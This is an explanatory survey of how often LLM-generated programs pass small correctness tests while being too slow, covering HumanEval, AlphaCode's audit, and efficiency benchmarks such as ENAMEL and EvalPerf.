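# Slow programs that pass correctness tests: how often generated code is inefficient, and whether rewards should check speed

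## Why a slow program passes a small test

Researchers usually check a program written by a large language model (LLM) by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. Each input and its expected output form a correctness test, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test. The inputs in the best-known test collections are very small. A program that would need hours for a list of ten thousand numbers finishes instantly on a list of six, so it passes and gets the same credit as a program that handles both lists in seconds.

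### What the tests contain and what they score

Two collections of programming problems from 2021 set the pattern for later ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 Python problems written by hand by OpenAI staff and collaborators. Each problem gives a function's name and arguments and a short description of what the function should do. It also has a working solution and a set of tests, 7.7 on average. A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) presented Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), 974 tasks written by crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python. An MBPP task typically has a one-sentence description and always has three tests. The working solution that comes with a problem is its reference solution, which many papers call the canonical solution.

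Earlier work often scored generated code by how closely its text resembled the reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, and that human developers judge code by running tests on it. That is a good argument about correctness, but scoring by tests also gives any two programs with the same outputs the same score, however different their running times.

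The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems on which a single generated program passes all the correctness tests. It is the k = 1 case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes. Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by generating n = 200 programs for each problem, counting the c programs that passed, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With k = 1, the formula simplifies to c/n. Their best-known model, Codex, had a pass@1 of 28.8%.

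Training also uses this kind of test. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A test-based reward is usually 1 if the generated program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A fast program and a slow one that both pass get the same reward, so nothing in the training favours the fast one. The tests can be as small as those in the benchmarks. *Code-A1* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train one model that writes code and another that writes tests, prints the eight tests for a function that finds every group of three numbers in a list that add up to a given sum. The longest list has eleven numbers.

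### How running time grows

Time complexity describes how the number of steps a program takes grows with the size n of its input. Doubling the input roughly doubles the steps of an O(n) program, quadruples those of an O(n²) program, and multiplies those of an O(n³) program by eight. Memory complexity describes how storage grows, in the same notation.

The notation leaves out fixed multipliers. If a loop runs about ten times faster in C++ than in Python at every input size, the two versions differ by a constant factor and have the same growth rate. A program is asymptotically slower than another when its running time has a higher growth rate, so the ratio of their running times increases without limit as inputs grow.

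A program can also take very different numbers of steps on two inputs of the same size, so it matters whether a growth rate describes the average case or the worst. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code*, give the example of searching for a short string of m letters inside a long one of n letters. The obvious program lines up the short string with each position in turn and compares letters until it finds a mismatch. On random letters, the mismatch comes almost at once, and the search takes about n + m steps. If the long string is a million a's and the short one is 999 a's followed by a b, every comparison runs to the last letter before it fails, and the search takes nearly a billion steps. O notation normally refers to the worst case unless stated otherwise.

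Programming contests reject slow programs by setting a time limit, after which the judges stop a program and count it as failed. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) explained for its 2013 finals that it rejects a submission that has not produced its output within the time printed beside the problem. The USACO Guide gives the USA Computing Olympiad's limits as 2 seconds for C++ and 4 for Java and Python, and conservatively estimates that the grading server performs 100 million operations a second. Contestants can therefore estimate a program's running time before writing any code. A handbook on the Swiss Olympiad in Informatics site gives the example of an O(n²) program on a list of 100,000 items, which needs 10 billion operations, or 100 seconds at the USACO rate. To keep limits achievable, the judges of the 2024 ICPC Latin American Regional solved every problem themselves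 in at least two groups of languages and based the limits on their own running times.

Software for scoring HumanEval has a time limit too. EvalScope, one such tool, allows 4 seconds per problem by default. This limit stops a program stuck in an endless loop, but a merely inefficient program will hit it only if some test gives it enough work.

### Three numbers that sum to zero

Problem 40 in HumanEval asks whether a list contains three elements at different positions that add up to zero. OpenAI's published reference solution uses three nested loops to try every triple. A list of n numbers has n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so the program takes O(n³) time.

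A faster program needs only two loops. For each element x, it starts an empty set and goes through the elements after x. If an element y is already in the set, three numbers sum to zero and the program stops. Otherwise, it adds −x−y to the set, the number that would complete a triple with x and y. Looking something up in a Python set normally takes about the same time however large the set is, so the work grows with the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2, and the program is O(n²). It uses more memory than the triple loop, which stores nothing extra, because the set can grow to nearly n numbers.

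For rough running times, suppose that Python gets through ten million passes of an inner loop per second, a tenth of the contest figure. Real machines will differ from this by a few times in either direction. If no triple sums to zero, so that both programs have to go all the way through, the figures are these:

| List length | Triples | Pairs | Three loops | Set and two loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
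| 6 | 20 | 15 | 2 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4,950 | 0.016 seconds | 0.0005 seconds |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,500 | 17 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 10,000 | 166,616,670,000 | 49,995,000 | 4.6 hours | 5 seconds |

An input of n elements has (n−2)/3 times as many triples as pairs. The ratio is about 333 for a thousand elements and 1.33 for six. Below five elements it is less than one, so the cubic program does less work than the quadratic one.

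HumanEval's nine tests for this problem are all small. Seven of the lists have four elements and one has a single element. The longest has six (2, 4, −5, 3, 9 and 7), and the triple loop stops there at its fifth attempt, because 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. Over all nine tests, the triple loop tries 32 triples. The set program checks 36 pairs in the version printed in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which skips one pair at the end of the list that cannot matter. By this count, the asymptotically slower program does less work. Timing the tests would not help much either, since both programs finish within microseconds and, as Le and colleagues point out, the operating system and the processor's cache make timings vary even between repeated runs of identical code.

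Under the same assumption, the triple loop would exceed a 4-second limit at about 620 numbers, and the set program at about 8,900. A single test with a list of 1,000 numbers would therefore fail the triple loop and pass the set program, if the list were the right kind.

The constant factor affects the input size at which a program becomes too slow. At 100 million steps a second, the triple loop processes a thousand numbers in 1.7 seconds, which would be just within the Olympiad's limit for C++. With ten thousand numbers, it would take 28 minutes.

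### Why a large input may not be enough

A list of 1,000 positive numbers works as a speed test because no three of them can sum to zero, so both programs have to finish their loops. If the first three numbers summed to zero, both programs would stop immediately and the list would be useless for this. The positive list is an example of a performance-stressing input, which is an input chosen for its size or structure to make an inefficient program run noticeably longer than an efficient one.

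The effect is starker when a program checks whether a number is prime. The reference solution for HumanEval's problem 31 divides n by every number from 2 up to n − 2 and stops as soon as one divides it evenly. The largest number in the tests is 255,379, which is 13,441 × 19, so the loop stops at 19, after 18 divisions. Another test uses 13,441, which is prime, so the loop runs to the end and does 13,438 divisions, about 750 times as many for a smaller number.

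A better program stops at the square root of n, because a number with no divisor from 2 up to its square root has no larger divisor except itself. It needs 114 divisions for 13,441. For 255,379, the largest input in the test suite, it needs 18, as many as the slow program, so timing both programs on that input would not show which is faster.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, use primality testing to warn against large random inputs. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a loop that tries divisors in order stops at its first step, and 77% have a divisor no greater than 7. Near one billion, only about one number in 21 is prime, so five random picks will include no prime nearly four times in five. With a prime of that size, the slow program would need around 100 seconds in Python and the better one about 0.003 seconds. Liu and colleagues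 had to find inputs like this to build EvalPerf, a benchmark for efficient code, and Qiu and colleagues had a human expert write worst-case inputs for their benchmark, ENAMEL.

### Slow positives and false positives

A program can pass its tests when it shouldn't in two ways. It is a false positive if it gives a wrong answer on a valid input that the tests leave out. It is a slow positive if it gives right answers but takes too much time or memory on some inputs the task allows. DeepMind made this distinction when it checked accepted programs by hand for AlphaCode, its contest programming system.

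Checking whether n is prime by trial division up to n − 2 always gives the right answer, but it is extremely slow for large primes. Qiu and colleagues mention the Fermat test as an efficient but wrong method. If n is a prime greater than 2, then 2 raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by n. A program can compute that remainder quickly and answer "prime" whenever it is 1. With the number 2 handled separately, this program passes all thirteen of HumanEval's primality tests. But it wrongly answers "prime" for 341, which is 11 × 31, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, so 2 to the power 340 also leaves remainder 1.

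Adding 341 to the tests would expose the Fermat program. More tests are generally a good remedy for false positives, because a wrong program fails on particular inputs, often small ones, and each new test is another chance to hit one. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct* (2023) describes EvalPlus, a method for extending test suites. Rescoring models on HumanEval with the extra tests lowered pass@1 by as much as 19.3%.

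Trial division gives the right answer on 341 and on any other small number added to the test. The triple loop is likewise correct on any short list. On a thousand extra lists of six numbers, it would take about 2 milliseconds in total and the set program about 1.5, a difference too small for any sensible time limit to detect. The slowness only becomes visible on larger inputs, so adding those would expose it, while adding more small ones would not.

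Small tests can also hide excessive memory use. *Mercury* (2024), a benchmark for code efficiency, reproduces a HumanEval program that passes all its tests but could run out of time or overflow the stack on a larger input. A function that calls itself once for each element of a long list can exhaust the stack, which is the memory that holds unfinished function calls.

### When slowness is a fault

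The triple loop is still a reasonable program for six numbers because it is short, easy to check and about as fast as anything else. Liu and colleagues point out that efficiency matters less at a tiny scale, where every growth rate looks the same. Slowness is a fault when the program's stated input range or intended use includes inputs large enough for it to matter.

Contest problems state the maximum input size, which shows how fast a program must be. HumanEval mostly leaves this open, and problem 40 gives no list length at all. An exception is problem 63, which defines a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three. The task is to compute the n-th term "efficiently". The reference solution calls itself three times for each term, so it computes the same values repeatedly. The largest test is n = 14, which takes 3,313 calls. At n = 50 it would take about 11 trillion calls,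 or 13 days at ten million calls a second, while a loop that keeps the last three terms would need 48 passes. The tests do not check for the efficiency the description requires, so the reference solution is itself a slow positive.

When a problem description doesn't specify input sizes, somebody has to decide which sizes count, and the number of slow positives depends on that decision. In problem 40, the triple loop finishes within a fiftieth of a second on lists of up to 100 elements, which is fast enough, but it can take several hours on lists of 10,000.

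## Hand inspection of programs that tests accepted

Contest problems state their largest input and their time limit, so a person can read a program that passed the tests and judge whether it is fast enough. DeepMind did this for AlphaCode and coined the term "slow positive" for a program that passes the tests but is too slow. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, found that a test suite could catch nearly every wrong program and still accept many slow ones.

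### The AlphaCode audit

The team wanted to know how far to trust the tests in CodeContests, its own collection of contest problems, so it compared them with the tests in HumanEval and in APPS, an earlier collection of 10,000 problems. From each collection, the team picked 50 random problems that a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had solved, and read one accepted program for each. The model had 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem.

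| Test suite | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow | Right but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | no figure | no figure |
| CodeContests before added tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests after added tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

The last column is the difference between the two columns before it. HumanEval has no figure for slowness because most of its problems set no time limit.

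Before the team added tests to CodeContests, 31 of the 50 programs inspected were wrong, 13 were right but too slow, and 6 were sound. Afterwards, 2 of 50 were wrong, 21 were right but too slow, and 27 were sound. The rise from 13 slow programs to 21 could be chance, because the two samples were separate and the team had also dropped problems with too few useful tests. It could also be a side effect of better tests, because when fewer wrong programs pass, a larger share of those that pass give right answers, and some of those are slow.

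Of the 50 programs, 21 (42%) were slow, but the sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 29% to 56%. The interval for the two wrong programs is 1% to 13%, so slow programs were clearly the more common problem in the final version.

### Why the added tests missed slow programs

The validation problems used in the audit came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. After a contest, the site shows its tests but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters, so the long inputs were missing from the start.

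A 400-character input holds about 200 one-digit numbers separated by spaces. At ten million checks a second, a program that tries all 1,313,400 triples of those numbers takes about 0.13 seconds, and one that tries every pair takes 2 milliseconds. If the problem allows 100,000 numbers, the program that tries every pair needs more than eight minutes to check all 5 billion pairs, but no 400-character input would reveal that slowness.

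Li and colleagues made their new tests by altering existing ones. They flipped bits in binary inputs, randomly raised or lowered whole numbers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. They ran 30 correct programs on each altered input and kept the input if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem.

These changes keep the input at about its original length, so they can expose many wrong programs but few slow ones. Problems whose input is a single large number are an exception, because a slow primality test can take minutes on 1,000,000,007, which has only ten digits. The team acknowledged that its tests still accepted slow but correct programs on a significant number of problems. DMC-Optim, a later dataset, is the same collection rebuilt with large inputs.

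### A million attempts at each problem

The 42% is a share of solved problems, and the search for solutions probably raised it. About 99% of AlphaCode's programs failed even the example tests in the problem statement. If a model makes a million attempts and hardly any are good, many of the programs that pass will do so because of a gap in the tests.

Later measurements on the same collection allow an estimate of the size of this effect. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran programs by human contestants on the CodeContests tests. Codeforces and other official judges had accepted half of these programs and rejected the other half for wrong answers, slowness or other failures. The CodeContests tests accepted 7.7% of the bad programs and 53.7% of the good ones, so about one accepted program in eight was bad. If only one program in a hundred had been good, the same two rates would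 have meant that 93% of the accepted programs were bad.

The tests also affected the selection by rejecting correct programs. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a program for each problem to check whether test inputs obey the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed this check. In more than 4,000 of the roughly 10,000 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions, partly because of these invalid inputs and partly because many problems have several right answers. Such a problem rarely counts as solved, so it would rarely reach an audit of accepted programs.

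For these reasons, the 42% doesn't apply to a model that gets one attempt per problem, and applies even less to the models of 2026. It also can't be subtracted from AlphaCode's headline result, in which the best model solved 34.2% of held-out problems, because that model was larger and could submit at most ten programs per problem. This problem doesn't affect AlphaCode's ranking in Codeforces contests, because Codeforces judged those programs on its own full tests.

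Reading a program shows how its running time grows with input size, which timing it on small tests cannot, but it doesn't always show whether the program is too slow. Li and colleagues print an AlphaCode program for a problem about typing with a backspace key, with strings of up to 100,000 letters and a limit of 2 seconds. The program repeatedly removes the first item from a Python list, and each time Python has to move every remaining item one place. It therefore takes O(n²) time on a problem that can be solved in O(n). Two identical strings of 100,000 letters require about 10 billion moves. But Python moves the items as a single block of memory, at billions of items a second, so the whole run might take a few seconds, and whether it meets the limit could depend on the machine.

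### A full score for a quadratic loop

The AlphaCode tests lacked long inputs because the team couldn't get them. Official contest tests don't have that problem, but they can also miss slow programs, as a case from October 2026 shows. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model trained to inspect programs. ARBITER receives the problem statement and the program, and can run code of its own. It returns a verdict and an explanation. If it predicts a failure, it also writes a short script that prints an input meant to trigger the failure. A separate judge checks whether the input obeys the problem's rules and whether the program fails on it.

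One submission to "Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples", a top-division USA Computing Olympiad problem, scored 100 out of 100 on the official tests. After its main calculation, which is efficient, the program groups cows with identical strategies. For a group of c cows, it adds up the whole numbers from 0 to c² − 1 one at a time, although a formula gives the sum in one step.

ARBITER first compared the program with a brute-force solver on small random inputs and found no wrong answers. It then checked the running time, found the loop, and wrote an input in which all 200,000 cows have the same strategy. Every game is a tie, so the right answer is 0, but the loop runs 200,000² = 4 × 10¹⁰ times. Even at 3 billion additions a second, that takes about 13 seconds, and the judge confirmed that the program exceeded the time limit.

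At 100 million steps a second, the loop would exceed a 2-second limit only if a group had at least roughly 14,000 cows. At 3 billion steps a second, the group would need roughly 77,000. The official tests evidently had no group that large. Random strategies would tend to spread the cows over many small groups, so a big random input could easily have failed to expose the fault too.

Deng and colleagues describe two officially accepted programs that ARBITER broke. One failed because of its running time. The other gave a wrong answer because it used zero both as a legal value and to mean that no value had been set. Their benchmark has 300 accepted programs, written by five language models and five human programmers, but they give no total for such cases, so there is no rate to compare with AlphaCode's.

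They also tested ARBITER on 1,046 programs submitted to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site. All of them had passed the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. ARBITER found a breaking input for 50.66% of the programs, or about 530. Of these inputs, 77.1% caused wrong answers and at least 11.8% caused time-limit failures, so between about 60 and 120 programs exceeded the time limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better, breaking 77.01% in a single response without tools. Every program in this set was faulty, so the figures measure how well a model finds faults, not how common faults are.

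An inspector's claim that a program is faulty also needs checking by running the program. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of ARBITER's explanations and judged 83% correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 alleged a fault in a program with full official marks, and no input confirmed the fault. The AlphaCode team's readers could have made similar mistakes. They could also have missed faults, and running the programs doesn't rule that out, because a breaking input may exist that nobody tried.

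### Slow and wrong programs in later audits

Most audits of contest tests since 2025 count slow and wrong programs together. Wang et al. and Zhou et al. use "false positive" for any program that the tests accept and the official judge rejects, so their false positives include slow positives. Zhou et al. found that four published test suites accepted 7.7% to 12.1% of the programs they should have rejected, while their own suite accepted 3.7%.

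Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating speed by removing the inputs designed to trigger time-limit failures from their suite and rescoring programs written by language models for 720 recent Codeforces problems. The false-positive rate went from 1.3% to 1.4%, which is within the margin of error. That could mean that few of the bad programs were merely slow, or that the suite's large random inputs still caught most of the slow ones.

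*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) examines programs that passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. LeetCode's own judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. These figures don't separate slow programs from wrong ones either.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate for more recent models. Shi and colleagues used a language model to write inputs aimed at particular weaknesses in programs. Adding these inputs to an existing suite lowered pass@1 from 83.3% to 81.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, and from 51.0% to 47.5% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. About 2% of the DeepSeek programs and 7% of the Qwen programs that had passed before now failed, for any reason. These shares are far below AlphaCode's 46%, but they come from stronger models and a better starting suite.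 They probably undercount slow programs, because Shi and colleagues list detecting time and memory failures as an open challenge for their method.

Records of human contests do separate wrong answers from time-limit failures. On Codeforces, contestants can earn points by "hacking" a rival's accepted program, which means finding an input that breaks it. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects about a million attempts. Of all attempts, 31.4% exposed a wrong answer and 9.1% caused a time-limit failure, so time-limit failures made up roughly one in five successful hacks. These shares reflect what contestants chose to attack as well as what was wrong with the programs.

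Hort and Moonen had to discard 104,765 of the 393,382 successful hacks because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs, a problem the AlphaCode team also encountered. A hack that forces a time-limit failure often needs as many lines of input as the problem allows, so the discarded hacks probably include a large share of those that exposed slowness.

Two other projects separate the categories for programs that had already failed. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) includes 100,000 rejected human submissions, each with the reason for its rejection. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) uses a separate label for correct algorithms that exceed the stated time or memory limits. Applying a similar label to accepted programs would give a count of slow positives.

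Some studies still judge contest programs on very few tests. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests. They ran each program on at most three public tests, with a limit of 5 seconds per test. When the models had to plan before coding, 314 of their programs failed, and only one of those exceeded the time limit. Jha and Jha concluded that the models struggle with correctness and not with efficiency, but concede that the light tests partly explain the result.

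For ARBITER's training data, Deng and colleagues assembled 20,000 programs written by language models, which an online judge had scored on full tests. Of the 7,950 that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100, 3,107 (39%) had failed for running too slowly. The team chose the programs by quota, so 39% isn't a general failure rate. But these programs had passed most of their tests, and many would probably have passed three short tests.

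## Benchmarks that rerun accepted programs on large inputs

Audits of contest programs are either small, because people have to read the code, or they count slow and wrong programs together. Two benchmarks from 2024, ENAMEL and EvalPerf, were designed to be more controlled. They take problems from HumanEval and similar collections, check generated programs for correctness in the usual way, and then run the correct ones on much larger inputs. Only the inputs change, so only they can explain a new failure. The benchmarks define "fast" very differently, which has a large effect on the scores.

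### ENAMEL's test levels

Qiu and colleagues built ENAMEL from 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They dropped the other 22 because the running time of their solutions doesn't depend on input size. Those solutions finish so quickly that timing them mostly measures fluctuations in the hardware, and language models do well on those problems anyway.

For each remaining problem, a human expert chose the algorithm with the best time complexity they could find, implemented it in several ways, and kept the fastest version. The expert also wrote the test generators, starting from ChatGPT drafts and adding corner cases to catch wrong programs and worst-case inputs to catch slow ones.

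The tests come in four levels. Level 0 has eight small tests and checks correctness. Levels 1, 2 and 3 have four tests each, with larger inputs at each level, and every level has the same time limit. A program that gives a wrong answer at any level scores nothing. A program that passes level 0 but times out at a later level still counts as correct for pass@1, and the evaluator skips the remaining levels.

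Qiu and colleagues use several levels because almost no program would finish a single very large test, and mediocre programs would then get the same result as terrible ones. Their example is HumanEval's problem 55, which asks for the n-th Fibonacci number.

- At level 0, n is at most 10. The simplest program calls itself twice for every number it needs, which takes 177 calls for n = 10, so it passes.
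- At level 1, n is at most 30. The same program now needs about 2.7 million calls and runs out of time. A loop that adds up the sequence from the start needs about 30 additions and passes.
- At level 2, n is at most 9,000, and the loop is too slow. A program can still pass by squaring a small table of numbers repeatedly, because each squaring doubles the position it has reached in the sequence. Fourteen doublings are enough to go past 9,000.
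- At level 3, n is at most 10,000. The squaring program is now slightly too slow, and only a "doubling" method passes. It also needs about fourteen steps, but it does fewer multiplications in each.

The first two cut-offs separate programs with different growth rates. The last one separates two O(log n) programs that differ by a constant factor, using inputs only 11% larger than those at the previous level.

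### The efficiency score

The time limit T for a problem is twice the expert solution's time on its slowest test. For each level, let t be the generated program's time on its slowest test and t* the expert solution's. A correct program's score for the level is

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*)

A program as fast as the expert's scores 1, and one that takes T or longer scores 0. The program's overall score e is a weighted average of the three levels, with slightly more weight on the hardest:

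e = (3f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃) / 10

A wrong program scores e = 0. On the Fibonacci problem, the program that calls itself twice scores 0, the loop scores about 0.3, and the squaring program can reach about 0.6.

The score is lenient on small inputs and very strict on the largest. Suppose the expert solution takes 0.01 seconds at level 1 and 1 second on the largest input, at level 3, so the time limit is 2 seconds. At level 3, a program that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 2 seconds scores 0. At level 1, a program that takes 1 second still scores about 0.5, although it takes 100 times as long as the expert solution.

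Using the maximum in the formula deals with a problem called right-censoring. When the evaluator stops a program at the time limit, we know only that the full run would have taken at least that long. Recording the limit as the running time makes the program look faster than it is. This distorts speedup, a common measure of efficiency that divides the reference solution's time by the program's. In the example above, a program stopped after 2 seconds would have a recorded speedup of 1/2 on the largest input, whether it needed 3 seconds or was stuck in an endless loop. The ENAMEL score falls smoothly to zero at the limit and stays there, so the unknown part of the running time doesn't affect it.

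The choice of efficiency measure changed the ranking of models. By ENAMEL's score, GPT-4 came second and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, came fourth. When Qiu and colleagues calculated average speedup for the same programs, Mixtral came second and GPT-4 fourth.

To score a model, Qiu and colleagues define eff@k as the expected value of the highest e among k generated programs, averaged over the problems. They estimate it by generating n programs for a problem, sorting the scores from lowest to highest as e₍₁₎ to e₍ₙ₎, and computing

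eff@k = Σ C(r−1, k−1) / C(n, k) × e₍ᵣ₎, for r from k to n

The fraction is the chance that the r-th lowest score is the highest in a random group of k. For k = 1, the formula gives the plain average, and if every score is 0 or 1, it becomes the usual formula for pass@k. Averaging over all possible groups also gives a steadier estimate than drawing one group of k programs. In a test with 100 programs per problem, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.08 for k = 10.

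To limit the effect of timing noise, the evaluator runs each test six times and combines the times using a method that outliers barely affect.

### Human solutions that were too slow

Qiu and colleagues first ran the datasets' reference solutions through ENAMEL's tests. Of the 142 solutions supplied with HumanEval, 34 exceeded the time limit and 11 were wrong. HumanEval+, EvalPlus's extended version of the dataset, has its own revised solutions, of which 27 exceeded the limit and 4 were wrong. So about a quarter of the HumanEval reference solutions and a fifth of the HumanEval+ ones were too slow by ENAMEL's standard.

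The slow solutions include the triple loop for three numbers that sum to zero and the HumanEval+ solution to problem 109, which asks whether a list can be put in order by moving items from the end to the front, one at a time. The HumanEval+ solution tries every rotation, which takes O(n²) time. The expert's program goes through the list once and checks that at most one number is smaller than the one before it, which takes O(n).

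Qiu and colleagues scored two programs that check whether a number is prime, using random inputs and their own expert-written inputs. Trial division scored 0.91 on the random inputs and 0.17 on the expert's. The Fermat test, which is fast but sometimes wrong, scored 1.25 on the random inputs because it was faster than the reference solution and none of those inputs exposed its errors. It scored 0 on the expert's inputs.

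### Model scores, then and now

Qiu et al. tested 30 language models available by 2024. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 0.831 and an eff@1 of 0.454. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest eff@1, 0.470, but a lower pass@1 than GPT-4, 0.796. Qiu and colleagues suggest that simple, slow algorithms are easier to write correctly, so a model that tries faster ones makes more mistakes.

Those models are long out of date, but *EffiPair* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) tested three newer ones on ENAMEL: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The table compares their results with some of the 2024 scores. Wrong programs score 0, so the last column divides eff@1 by pass@1 to give the average score of the correct programs.

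| Programs | pass@1 | eff@1 | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval reference solutions | 0.908 | 0.455 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval+ reference solutions | 0.972 | 0.513 | 0.53 |
| Code Llama 7B Python | 0.373 | 0.247 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.789 | 0.401 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.831 | 0.454 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.796 | 0.470 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.838 | 0.498 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.944 | 0.562 | 0.60 |
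| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.937 | 0.564 | 0.60 |

The newer models solve far more of the problems, but their correct programs are hardly more efficient by this measure than GPT-4 Turbo's were in 2024. Most of the rise in eff@1 comes from writing fewer wrong programs. The figures in the last column are hard to compare because each model solves a different set of problems. Code Llama 7B probably has the highest figure in the table because it solved mostly easy problems, where the obvious program is already fast.

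### How much the expert standard lowers the scores

GPT-4's eff@1 is 0.454, and HumanEval's own reference solutions score 0.455. Among correct programs, GPT-4's average efficiency score is slightly higher than that of either set of human-written references. ENAMEL therefore shows that the models fell well short of an expert trying to write the fastest possible program, but not that they wrote slower code than the people who wrote HumanEval.

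Some of the shortfall has little to do with algorithms. Problem 98 asks for the number of uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. The straightforward program goes through the string once, which is already O(n), and few programmers would call it inefficient. The expert's program does the same work several times faster with one of Python's built-in text functions, so the straightforward program gets almost no credit. Averaged over the models, pass@1 for this problem was 0.50 and eff@1 was 0.03.

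Qiu and colleagues also varied the time limit for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Time limit, as a multiple of the expert's slowest time | eff@1 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.421 |
| 2 (the default) | 0.470 |
| 2.5 | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 3.5 | 0.541 |

GPT-4 Turbo's pass@1 would normally limit its score to about 0.80, and it loses about a third of that even when its programs are allowed 3.5 times the expert's time. Some of its programs must be much slower than the expert's, but the table doesn't show how many have a worse growth rate, because an O(n) program four times slower than the expert's would also score 0 on the largest input.

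Qiu and colleagues selected 20 problems to test algorithm design. On these, the best algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with input size than that of the obvious ones. ChatGPT scored 0.488 on pass@1 and 0.120 on eff@1. With 100 attempts at each problem, it found at least one correct program 95% of the time, but its eff@100 was only 0.483, the highest of any model tested on this set. Llama 3 70B did better on the first attempt, with a pass@1 of 0.660 and an eff@1 of 0.246. The set is small and the scores are for models from 2024, but the gap between correctness and efficiency is much wider here than on the full benchmark.

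On a separate set of 75 problems, programs differ mainly in how they implement the algorithm. Repeated attempts helped much more on this set. Phind Code Llama V2, an open model, had an eff@1 of 0.351 and an eff@100 of 0.732. Qiu and colleagues think the improvement is mostly luck, because generating many programs gives many equivalent versions, some of which happen to be fast.

Qiu and colleagues also told the models to write "the most efficient algorithm", which changed Llama 3 70B's eff@1 from 0.421 to 0.418 and Mixtral 8x22B's from 0.408 to 0.426. The task in problem 36 is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. Both models wrote programs that check every number. When asked to improve the code, they made it somewhat faster, but it remained O(n). They still wrote O(n) programs when the prompt named the right technique, which builds up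 the count digit by digit and takes O(log n) time.

Problem 36 sets no limit on n. At ten million checks per second, the simple program takes a tenth of a second for n = 1 million and about 28 hours for n = 1 trillion.

The newer models seem able to write faster programs than the ones they write first. Hajizadeh and Jana generated three programs per problem and kept the fastest correct one, which raised GPT-5 mini's eff@1 from 0.562 to 0.697 and DeepSeek's from 0.564 to 0.712. They then showed each model a fast program beside a similar but slower one, with a summary of where each spent its time, and asked for a better version. After two rounds, GPT-5 mini scored 0.725 and DeepSeek 0.776. For all three models, keeping the fastest correct program accounted for at least 70% of the total gain.

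Hajizadeh and Jana also tested LLM4EFFI, an earlier method in which the model chooses an algorithm before it writes and refines the code. It raised DeepSeek's eff@1 to 0.759, far more than the prompts of 2024 achieved, but lowered pass@1 from 0.937 to 0.887 and used about 150 times as much text. With GPT-4o mini, it lowered eff@1 from 0.498 to 0.425.

### How EvalPerf makes its inputs

An expert has to write every ENAMEL solution and test generator by hand, which is hard for thousands of problems. Liu and colleagues automated most of the work for EvalPerf. They started with 563 problems, 164 from HumanEval+ and 399 from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests. They generated 50 programs per problem with each of 21 open models and kept those that passed the correctness tests.

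Language models struggle to write large inputs directly, because a list of a million numbers is too long to write out and the model is likely to break the input's format. Liu and colleagues instead asked a model to write a short program that produces the input. The prompt contained a correct solution and two worked examples. The model first had to work out the input format, the solution's time and memory complexity, and what kind of input would make the solution slow. It then wrote a function with one parameter, the scale, where a larger scale should mean a more demanding input. In their example for primality testing, the function counts down from the scale until it finds a prime.

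EvalPerf uses 16 input generators for each problem. Each generator starts at a scale of 2, and the scale doubles until a correct program takes more than 20 seconds or uses more than 16 gigabytes of memory. EvalPerf discards generators that crash or produce invalid inputs. WEDGE, a later method, improves on EvalPerf's inputs.

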